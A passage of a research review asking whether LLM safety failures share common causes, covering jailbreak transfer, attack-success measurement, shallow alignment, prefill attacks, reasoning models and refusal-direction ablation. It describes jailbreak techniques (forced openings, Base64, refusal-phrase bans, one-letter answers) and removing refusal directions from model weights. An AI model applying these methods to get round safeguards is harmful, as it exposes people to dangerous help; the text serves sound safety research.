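# Do Safety Failures in Language Models Share a Few Underlying Causes?

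## How safeguards fail, and what a shared cause would look like

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon, and most companies that offer them to the public add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Neither safeguard is dependable. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen published attacks against ten models from 2023 to 2025. Some of the newer models resisted most of the attacks, but for every model, at least one attack succeeded in more than half of the attempts.

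Researchers disagree about why safeguards fail. Some think the failures come from a few weaknesses that all models share because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Others think each model has its own gaps, left by its particular data and accidents of its training. If models share a weakness, one fix might work for all of them, but an attacker could also develop an attack on a free model and then use it on a commercial one.

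### How developers build a chat model

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from an enormous amount of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe the two usual methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests, with refusals as the answers to imitate or prefer.

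A filter is a separate classifier, often a smaller AI model, that reads the user's request or the model's answer and decides whether to let it through. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with such classifiers for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that sends flagged requests to a less capable model instead of ending the conversation. Filters can also block harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic accepted some of these errors for Fable 5.1 when it chose a wide safety margin. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes the general strategy as defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

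### Three failures, with a harmless example

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) studied these failures without any dangerous content. They defined an output as unsafe if it contained the word "purple" and safe otherwise. When asked what colour red and blue paint make, a model trained to avoid unsafe outputs answers without using the word, which counts as a refusal in this setup.

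If a user asks the question plainly and the model answers "purple", that is a refusal failure, because the model's training should have prevented the answer. If the model evades the plain question but says the word when the user adds some odd text, the altered question is a jailbreak and the answer is again a refusal failure. A filter bypass occurs when forbidden content gets past a filter meant to stop it, whatever the model's training was like. For example, a filter might search answers for the English word while the model answers in French. That is a bypass if the developer wanted to keep the colour out of the conversation in any language. An attacker who faces both safeguards has to get past both.

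The French answer gets through because the rule was badly written. Kim and colleagues tested whether training fails even when the rule is perfect, using an unambiguous rule against the word "purple". They trained three small open models on examples of good and bad answers. Before training, Vicuna avoided the word on only 10.9% of test questions; afterwards all three models avoided it on 100%. The researchers then used full access to each model to search for text that would bring the word back when added to a question. With these strings added, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Further training on ten of the strings gave complete protection against ten new ones made in the same way, but a fresh search against the retrained models brought avoidance down to 8.7%, 0% and 7.7%. A filter that rejected any output containing the word did work, which is guaranteed for a rule this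 simple.

So a vague definition of harm cannot fully explain jailbreaks. The similar failures of three models also suggest a common cause, but only weakly, since all three belong to the Llama family.

### Activations, directions and cosine similarity

Some of the evidence about causes comes from inside the models. A language model is a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. Each layer updates a token's activation using that token and the ones before it. The last token's activation after the final layer determines which token the model produces next.

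One can think of an activation, which is a list of numbers, as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is where an arrow points, regardless of its length. Researchers often find a direction by averaging the activations for requests the model refuses and subtracting the average for requests it answers. The refusal direction, one candidate for a shared internal cause, comes from a calculation of this kind.

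To compare two directions a and b, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine close to 0, so a value of 0.3 can be far from what chance would produce. The overlap is still modest, because the share of one arrow's squared length that lies along the other is the square of the cosine, in this case only 0.09.

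Cosine similarity works within one model but not directly between two, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of dimensions. Angell and colleagues instead check whether prompts that are close neighbours in one model are also close neighbours in the other.

### Four levels at which a cause can be shared

Safety failures can share a cause at four levels, and much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from confusing them. The most visible level is the technique. Two attackers who each add a searched-for string to the purple question are using the same technique, even if the strings have nothing in common. The second level is the change inside the model. One string might weaken the internal signal that leads to evasion, while another makes the model misread the question so that the signal never arises. The third is the training that left the weakness.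 Two models might share a weakness because both were trained to evade using only plainly worded questions. The fourth is the design of the whole system, such as a developer's decision to check questions but not answers.

Models can differ widely in how vulnerable they are to the same attack technique. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, an attack called LLM-Adaptive, which tailors a prompt's wording to the target model, succeeded more than 90% of the time on six of the ten models and 5% of the time or less on the other four. Because the technique was the same throughout, the difference must lie in the models or in the safeguards around them.

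Overall averages can hide such differences. The thirteen attacks have nearly the same average success rate on Mistral-7B (61.9%) and DeepSeek-v3 (61.6%). But an attack that scrambles the order of the text worked in 26% of attempts on Mistral and 80.5% on DeepSeek, while one that puts the request in cipher worked in 68% of attempts on Mistral and 40% on DeepSeek.

Conversely, different techniques may lead to a similar internal state. When Xu and colleagues plotted activations, prompts from different attacks formed separate clusters in an early layer, but in a deep layer the jailbreak prompts all lay in a region away from ordinary requests. This fits the idea that different attacks exploit the same weakness, but does not establish it. Jailbreak prompts differ from ordinary requests in subject and style as well as in effect, and any of these differences could explain the separation.

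The same safety training can also produce different internal changes. Two copies of a model could go through it from different random starting points and learn to refuse in different ways. Different prompts would then get past each copy, even though both were trained on data with the same gap.

### What each view predicts

Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are "not idiosyncratic quirks of individual safety-tuned models" but exploit ways of representing text that models share. This view and the opposing view lead to different predictions.

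| Kind of evidence | If a few causes are common to all models | If causes are particular to each model |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer between models | A jailbreak found on one model often works on others, even from other developers | It seldom works elsewhere, except on close relatives |
| Transfer between attack types | A model that is weak against one technique tends to be weak against others | Weakness against one technique reveals little about the rest |
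| Internal measurements | Different jailbreaks shift activations along the same few directions, with counterparts in other models | The shifts vary from attack to attack and from model to model |
| Reach of a fix | A defence built against some attacks also stops new ones, and the same method works on other models | A defence stops roughly what its developers built it to stop |

These are two extremes, and a model could easily fall between them, sharing one weakness with all other models and having a hundred of its own. Each kind of evidence can also be misleading.

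A jailbreak may seem to transfer only because the second model refuses very little, so a fair test also needs to measure how often that model answers the same request without the jailbreak. A jailbreak may also fail to transfer even when both models share the underlying weakness, because a string found by searching against one model may fit that model's peculiarities. A search on the second model might then find a different string just as quickly.

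Activations just before the answer should look somewhat alike across successful jailbreaks, whatever the method, because each one ends with the model starting to comply. It is more informative to remove a direction from the activations (ablation) or add it (steering) and see whether refusals change. The purple experiment shows that a fix's success depends heavily on the attacker. The retrained models looked completely safe against new strings of a familiar kind, but had almost no defence when the attacker ran the search again.

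### Universal across requests or across models

The word "universal" also causes confusion, because a universal jailbreak may work on only one model. The term means a single reusable prompt or method that works for most harmful requests in some domain, such as cybersecurity. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) separates universality from transfer between models in both its title and its experiments. The researchers first looked for text that worked across many requests on a single model, and then for text that also worked across several models. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, as reported by SecurityBrief UK, also scores breadth separately from how much capability the attacker gains.

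An attack can be universal across requests or across models, and each kind supports a different conclusion. If one piece of text gets a model to answer hundreds of unrelated requests it would normally refuse, that model's refusals probably depend on something they have in common. To learn whether other models share that weakness, one has to test whether the same attack works on them too.

Xu and colleagues measure how evenly an attack's success is spread across models, using an index borrowed from economics. They take each model's share of the attack's total success, square the shares and add them up. Over ten models, the index is 0.1 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. ActorBreaker, an attack that proceeds over several turns of conversation, is close to even at 0.11. LLM-Adaptive scores 0.16, about what an attack would get by working equally well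 on six models and never on the other four. But these attacks can produce new prompts for each target, so a low index shows that a technique is widely effective but doesn't show whether one fixed prompt works across models.

### Attack success rate, and who decides what counts

Nearly all of this evidence rests on the attack success rate: the share of attempts in which a judge, human or automated, finds that the model gave the harmful help asked for. In practice many papers count requests instead of attempts, and treat a request as a success if any one of several attempts gets through. The difference is large. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

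1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses 392 because an earlier paper had allowed its own attack that many responses per request and a rival attack only one. The earlier paper reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for the rival and concluded that its method was more effective, but those figures cannot support that conclusion because the two attacks had different numbers of attempts.

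Repeating a harmful request can get past a model's refusal even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, in their original wording. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, at an ordinary randomness setting, half of the requests got at least one answer that their strictest judge counted as harmful help. In an informal check by hand, the figure was 42%.

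The judge matters at least as much as the number of attempts. The simplest judge checks for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if none appears. It therefore counts useless answers as successes, as long as they don't contain one of those phrases. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

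Their alternative, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 forbidden requests and a judge that scores how much use a response would be to the person asking. A language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. With r equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c for the two ratings, the score is

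(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with no useful content. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.875. To check StrongREJECT's scores, Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 responses from 0 to 1. On average, phrase matching overrated the responses by 0.48 and StrongREJECT by 0.01. Phrase matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

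Souly and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks make models less capable by running them on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests anyway. Any drop in the quality of its answers must therefore come from the jailbreak's effect on ability. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers the most. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

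A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success will exaggerate transfer in particular. An attack that confuses one model instead of getting it to comply is likely to confuse many others in the same way, and each confused answer counts as another success. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded on 92%, 100% and 96% of requests on three models when judged by phrase matching, but on only 2%, 6% and 0% when a language model applied StrongREJECT's instructions. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected responses had merely translated the request back into English. Angell and colleagues had the same problem in their transfer experiments and chose StrongREJECT for that reason.

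Judging errors can also make models appear to differ when they don't. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. If the judge's errors overcount failures on one system and undercount them on the other, the measured failure rates could be 60% and 46%. That difference would look like evidence for causes specific to each model, while wrongly counting a failure on every model would suggest a shared cause.

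According to *JailMeter* (2026), which proposes a rival judge, the clutter that jailbreaks add to responses can badly distort StrongREJECT's scores. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels, five of which used the same underlying language model. StrongREJECT matched the human label on 89.5% of responses in one collection and 93.0% in another, which came from the JailMeter project. It ranked second on both, ahead of JailMeter and behind JADES, a judge that splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Both collections are only in English, so the results don't show how well any of these judges handles attacks that rely on translation.

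## Causes in training: conflicting goals, gaps in coverage and shallow refusals

Almost all chat models go through pretraining, then training to follow instructions, then safety training. If this process itself leaves weaknesses, models from different companies should fail in similar ways despite using different data. Researchers have traced jailbreaks to three possible weaknesses. Safety training may conflict with the training that makes a model helpful, it may cover too few kinds of request, or it may change little beyond the first few words of an answer.

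### Conflicting goals

The idea that training goals conflict comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which calls the problem competing objectives. A jailbreak can set safety training against the rest of a model's training by adding a harmless-looking instruction that is hard to follow while refusing. One jailbreak in the paper told the model to begin its response with an enthusiastic agreement. Instruction training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the agreement. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in the pretraining text, so the model then answers the request.

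To test this, Wei and colleagues changed only the part of the prompt meant to create the conflict. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and labelled the answers by hand. On GPT-4, the enthusiastic opening worked for 7 requests, while a neutral greeting in its place worked for 2. Another jailbreak, which banned the usual phrases of refusal, worked for 8 requests on GPT-4 and 5 on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. When the researchers reversed its rules to encourage apologies, it never worked on either model. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one request and Claude none.

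The wording therefore has the effect the explanation requires, though the counts are small. The half of the test with the enthusiastic opening is also uninformative about Claude, because Claude refused every request in it.

### Gaps in coverage

Wei and colleagues named the second weakness mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand requests in a form it never learned to refuse. Their main example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, which large models pick up from the web. GPT-4 complied with 11 of 32 requests that were written in Base64 and asked for answers in Base64, and Claude complied with 12. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only one, because it mostly couldn't read them. The weakness appeared only in the more capable models, since a model must first acquire an ability before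 its safety training can fail to cover it.

Even this example is only partly due to gaps in coverage. When the researchers encoded the request but let the model answer in plain English, the jailbreak worked for only 3 requests on GPT-4 and none on Claude. Much of the effect came from encoding the answer, and the researchers suggest that the opening of an answer influences whether the model refuses here too, as it does when a jailbreak dictates the first words.

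Their strongest jailbreaks combined several techniques from both categories and succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. An attacker who could pick the best of 28 jailbreaks for each request would have succeeded on all 32 requests with either model. The researchers then tried their three best jailbreaks on 317 more requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. The two ideas are clearly useful for inventing jailbreaks, but it is harder to establish whether they correctly identify the causes, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could offer only "indirect confirmation".

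A more direct test is to add the missing kind of example to the training data and see whether the failures stop. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) did this for harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past, which models often answered. After fine-tuning on such examples, a model could refuse these requests, which supports the coverage explanation. But refusal training had already carried over to other languages and some encodings, which look much stranger than a change of tense. The paper's tentative explanation is that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently. If so, one can't tell what safety training covers by looking at the prompts.

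The gap also appears in new uses of models. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), frontier models that refused requests in chat did not always refuse them when controlling a robot. The study used one wording per task and few trials, so the rates are rough, but mismatched generalisation predicts this kind of failure.

### Refusals that rest on the first few words

A third explanation concerns the model's answer rather than the user's request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) first tested base models, which have been through pretraining but not safety training. Meta's Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers forced its answers to start with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Google's Gemma, it fell from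 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The models had already learned in pretraining that a refusal, once started, usually continues. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to start with such a phrase.

To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, they compared each safety-trained model with its base version one token at a time. Both models read the same request and the same harmful answer up to position t, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

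D(t) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. If the safety-trained model gives them 99% and 1% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.2. If both models give them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.

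The safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma diverged from their base models much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, a safety-trained model therefore continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. It helps explain why Llama 2's chat version produced harmful output 42.1% of the time when it was made to start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

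Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning rewards a model based on its own answers, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training has little to penalise later in the answer.

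Qi and colleagues tried writing those unnatural examples as a remedy. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests, and half the time they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

| Attack on Llama 2's chat model | Success before | Success after |
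|---|---|---|
| Forced harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Searched-for string, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Searched-for string, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling at many randomness settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling at many randomness settings, third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The results in the top two rows are the least surprising, because the new training data closely resembled the attack. The strings found by search are a better test, because the training data contained none of them. They are designed to make an agreeable opening likely, and their success rate fell by half or more. Nearly a fifth of these attempts still worked, so the opening can't be the only reason they succeed.

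Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and that token probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. When they modified fine-tuning to keep the probabilities of early tokens close to their original values, while constraining later tokens only loosely, the rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for normal fine-tuning. This intervention is stronger evidence that the early tokens matter than the divergence measurements alone.

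### Is shallow safety training inevitable?

Two later papers argue that the shortcut follows from how language models learn. According to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction, whether the method is supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or preference optimisation. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) starts from a model's tendency to continue consistently with the text so far. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the training signal stays concentrated on early tokens and leaves predictions of later ones close to the base model's. If these arguments are right, shallow alignment is a very widely shared cause, because developers everywhere use these methods.

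This weakness comes from usual training practice, and developers can reduce it by training differently. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order in which preference optimisation presents its examples. Across three models, the training suppressed harmful answers about three times as strongly in total. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models resisted forced openings better.

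Usual practice had not changed much by early 2026. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that forcing the opening of a model's reply worked to some degree on all 50 open models they tested. Larger models were generally no safer, though some reasoning models were partly resistant.

The same repair can also work very differently across models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a training method designed against jailbreaks in the prompt. The method also reduced the average success rate of forced openings across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but they still succeeded more than 83% of the time on Llama 3 8B. All five models share this weakness, but its size or basis evidently differs in at least one of them.

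Even deep into a harmful answer, a model with shallow refusals still has information that the answer is harmful, but it doesn't act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the activations there. The further a harmful answer had gone, the easier it was to distinguish from a harmless one using those activations.

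### Reasoning models

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 used models that answer immediately. Many newer models, called reasoning models, write out a chain of thought before the answer. In principle, this could cure shallow refusals, since a model that begins badly has hundreds of words in which to correct itself.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little sign of that in four open models. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations, to predict from the first token of the chain of thought whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one request the model would refuse and one it would answer, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance.

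Early predictability could simply mean that most requests are easy to classify, as the researchers point out. So they also cut each chain of thought off at various points and sampled eight continuations. If a fraction q of the continuations refuse, the quantity

4q(1 − q)

is 1 when they split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After the first fifth of the chain of thought, its average was already below 0.2, roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split. Sentences in which the model seemed to change its mind usually had no measurable effect on the outcome. Switching the reasoning off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, and for no model did reasoning reduce both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests.

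Many defences for reasoning models also made them refuse more harmless requests. One training method cut harmful answers from 86.9% to 30.9% in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%.

The chain of thought does affect whether a model refuses some requests. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) selected requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning. In a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. They had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model also trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, as one would expect if the shared training data had caused the weakness. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B,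 which was explicitly trained to reason about its safety rules, the outcome was determined more gradually.

Other reasoning models fail just before they answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect refusal and followed its score through the chain of thought. In several poorly protected models, the score stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-protected models showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Removing 3% of the heads reduced attack success to below 10%.

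That is close to the opposite of a refusal that exists only in the first few words, so the original account does not apply unchanged to reasoning models. A looser version, in which the early part of the output largely determines the outcome, fits several of them, but not those that lose their refusal at the last moment. It also need not fit future models. In *SAVeR²* (2026), researchers trained a reasoning model for safety and repeated the token-by-token comparison with its base model. The two models differed greatly throughout responses to harmful requests, but only slightly on ordinary ones.

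### What happens when the answer must be one letter

One experiment comes closer to showing a conflict between goals inside a model. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, both in their original multiple-choice form and as open questions. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions that Llama refused more than half the time in open form. They answered these questions correctly about as often as the others, so they clearly had the knowledge.

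The researchers then examined the parts of the prompt separately. They tracked the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals to open questions and 1.7% of its other answers. On questions that Llama usually refused, this probability stayed around 0.5 when the prompt contained the options, and remained substantial when they added a sentence describing the task as multiple choice. The probability fell to about 0.05 when they told the model to reply with only a letter. Three wordings of this instruction had the same effect.

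This most directly supports the competing-objectives explanation, because an instruction with no harmful content was enough to suppress refusal. A further test of the competition itself involved switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and that of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. However, the recovery of refusal was small and didn't occur in Qwen.

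The other explanations are still possible. A one-letter reply rules out the words that normally begin a refusal, and a shallow refusal depends on those words. Safety training may also contain few exam questions, which would be a gap in coverage.

An earlier study of 14 models, *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), helps to separate conflict from coverage. It turned harmful requests into multiple-choice questions with only harmful options. On the Chinese questions, attack success rose from 1.0% to 31.0% for GPT-4o and from 0.0% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but reached only 1.7% for GPT-5. The study then added a refusal as a fifth option. If conflict causes the failures, this option should prevent them, because the model can now follow the instruction and refuse at the same time. On the English questions, success fell from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o and from 96.7% to 6.7%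 for DeepSeek. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%.

Broader training coverage worked for Llama. The researchers fine-tuned it on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones paired with normal answers, and its failure rate on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65% to 0%. The same jailbreak may therefore exploit mainly conflicting goals in one model and mainly a gap in training coverage in another. This evidence is not conclusive, because the extra option also serves as a reminder that refusal is allowed, and extra training could resolve a conflict as well as fill a gap.

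### What would count against these explanations

Researchers still commonly sort jailbreaks into Wei and colleagues' two categories, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) treats the two as a complete classification and places jailbreaks found by automated search under competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats combinations of techniques as evidence of mismatched generalisation, although Wei and colleagues built their combinations from both categories. Nearly any jailbreak either gives the model a reason to comply or looks unlike the safety training data, and many do both. The categories can therefore fit a new jailbreak after it succeeds without having helped anyone predict it.

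These categories are also poor predictors of which jailbreaks will work. Wei and colleagues attributed several techniques to gaps in coverage. One of these, burying the request among unrelated ones, worked for 15 of the 32 requests on Claude v1.3, while another, replacing letters with similar-looking numbers, worked for none. Popular role-play jailbreaks, which they attributed to conflicting goals, always failed on Claude, but one of them worked for 75% of requests on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against harmful role play, so the company's choice of training data predicted the result better than the category did.

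The categories lead to one testable prediction, that if a jailbreak exploits an ability that safety training missed, the harmful answer can only be as good as that ability. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), a study of models fine-tuned to be susceptible to jailbreaks, supports this prediction. It found that many jailbreaks based on ciphers or rarely used languages got worse answers than their low refusal rates would suggest. These jailbreaks should become more dangerous as models get better at those ciphers and languages.

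Removing the conflict failed to restore refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, and if that were the usual result, it would count against the competing-objectives explanation. The coverage explanation is harder to test. In the experiment with the word "purple", a new search for strings still defeated the retrained models. This could mean that coverage isn't the cause, or that the new strings fell outside what the training covered. To make the explanation testable, researchers have to say in advance which inputs count as covered. Repeated failures on those inputs would then refute it.

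Shallow alignment is the easiest of the three explanations to test, because researchers can measure how deep a model's alignment goes. They could do this for many models and see whether those with deeper alignment resist jailbreaks better, including jailbreaks that do not target the opening of the answer. If they didn't, depth would matter much less than Qi and colleagues suppose. If they did, the other two explanations could still hold, because conflicting goals and gaps in coverage explain why a refusal might never begin, whereas shallow training explains why nothing stops the model once it has started to comply.

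## A refusal signal inside the model: one direction or several

Safety training can only change what a model does by changing its activations, so the difference between refusing and complying must show up there. In many open models, removing a single direction from the activations makes the model answer most of the harmful requests it used to refuse. Later experiments found more structure around that direction, and researchers disagree about how much the extra structure matters.

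### Finding the direction and removing it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five series: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The smallest had 1.8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest had 72 billion. The researchers gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the tokens between the instruction and the reply. Those tokens are the same in every prompt, so any difference in their activations must come from the instruction. At each layer and each of these positions, they subtracted one average from the other:

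r = (mean activation for harmful instructions) − (mean activation for harmless instructions)

This produced many candidate directions for each model. The researchers kept the one that worked best on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. It had to stop refusals when removed and cause them when added, while changing as little else as possible.

To remove a direction from an activation x, one first scales r to length 1 and then computes

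x′ = x − (x · r) r

The product x · r measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. Steering does the reverse and pushes the activation along r by a chosen amount α:

x′ = x + αr

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with x = (3, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Then x · r = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Ablation gives (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), which is at right angles to r, since 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0. Steering with α = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6), which raises the component along r from 2.6 to 4.6. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, and ablation removes only the component along r.

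Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and every token, so that later layers could not restore it. To steer the models, they added the full difference between the averages at a single layer. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusals in every model, and a separate classifier confirmed that many of the answers were harmful. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests; for example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it might be dangerous.

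An equivalent change to the model's parameters makes the ablation permanent. On 159 other harmful requests, this change raised the attack success rate from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B and from 8.5% to 78.0% for Qwen 72B. Most of the altered models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, but all of them did worse on a test of truthfulness, which includes some questions close to topics that models refuse.

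Llama 2 was harder to change. With its default system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, ablation raised attack success to only 22.6% for the 7B model and 4.4% for the 70B model. Without that prompt, the figures were 79.9% and 62.9%. The researchers note that an attacker with a copy of the model can drop the prompt. Still, the results with the prompt are an early sign that a model can still refuse after this direction is removed.

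### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect and acknowledged that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. Their method can't distinguish these possibilities, because the harmful instructions were also the ones that the models refused.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by measuring them at different tokens. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they took a harmfulness direction from the instruction itself and a refusal direction from the tokens after it. Adding the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the instruction. In one of their tests, models had to answer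 "Certainly" or "No" to a prompt worded so that judging the instruction harmful would lead to one answer and being pushed towards refusal would lead to the other.

A model can therefore fail by not registering that a request is harmful, or by registering the harm and answering anyway. It may also judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it, according to the researchers' summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* on the forum LessWrong.

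Although steering can separate the harmfulness and refusal signals, in ordinary use one largely predicts the other. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured both as Zhao and colleagues had, on a scale whose unit is the normal spread among 10,000 harmless requests. Refused requests scored 6.3 to 8.3 on the refusal direction, answered requests scored 2.5 to 3.1, and the refusal score followed the harmfulness score. *HARC* (2026) also finds the signals separable and proposes training that ties them together.

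### Cones of directions

Averaging finds one direction per layer and position, but others might work too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others by starting from a random direction and adjusting it step by step until it met three conditions. Ablating the direction had to make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests.

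They then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. Take two directions b₁ and b₂ at right angles. The combinations

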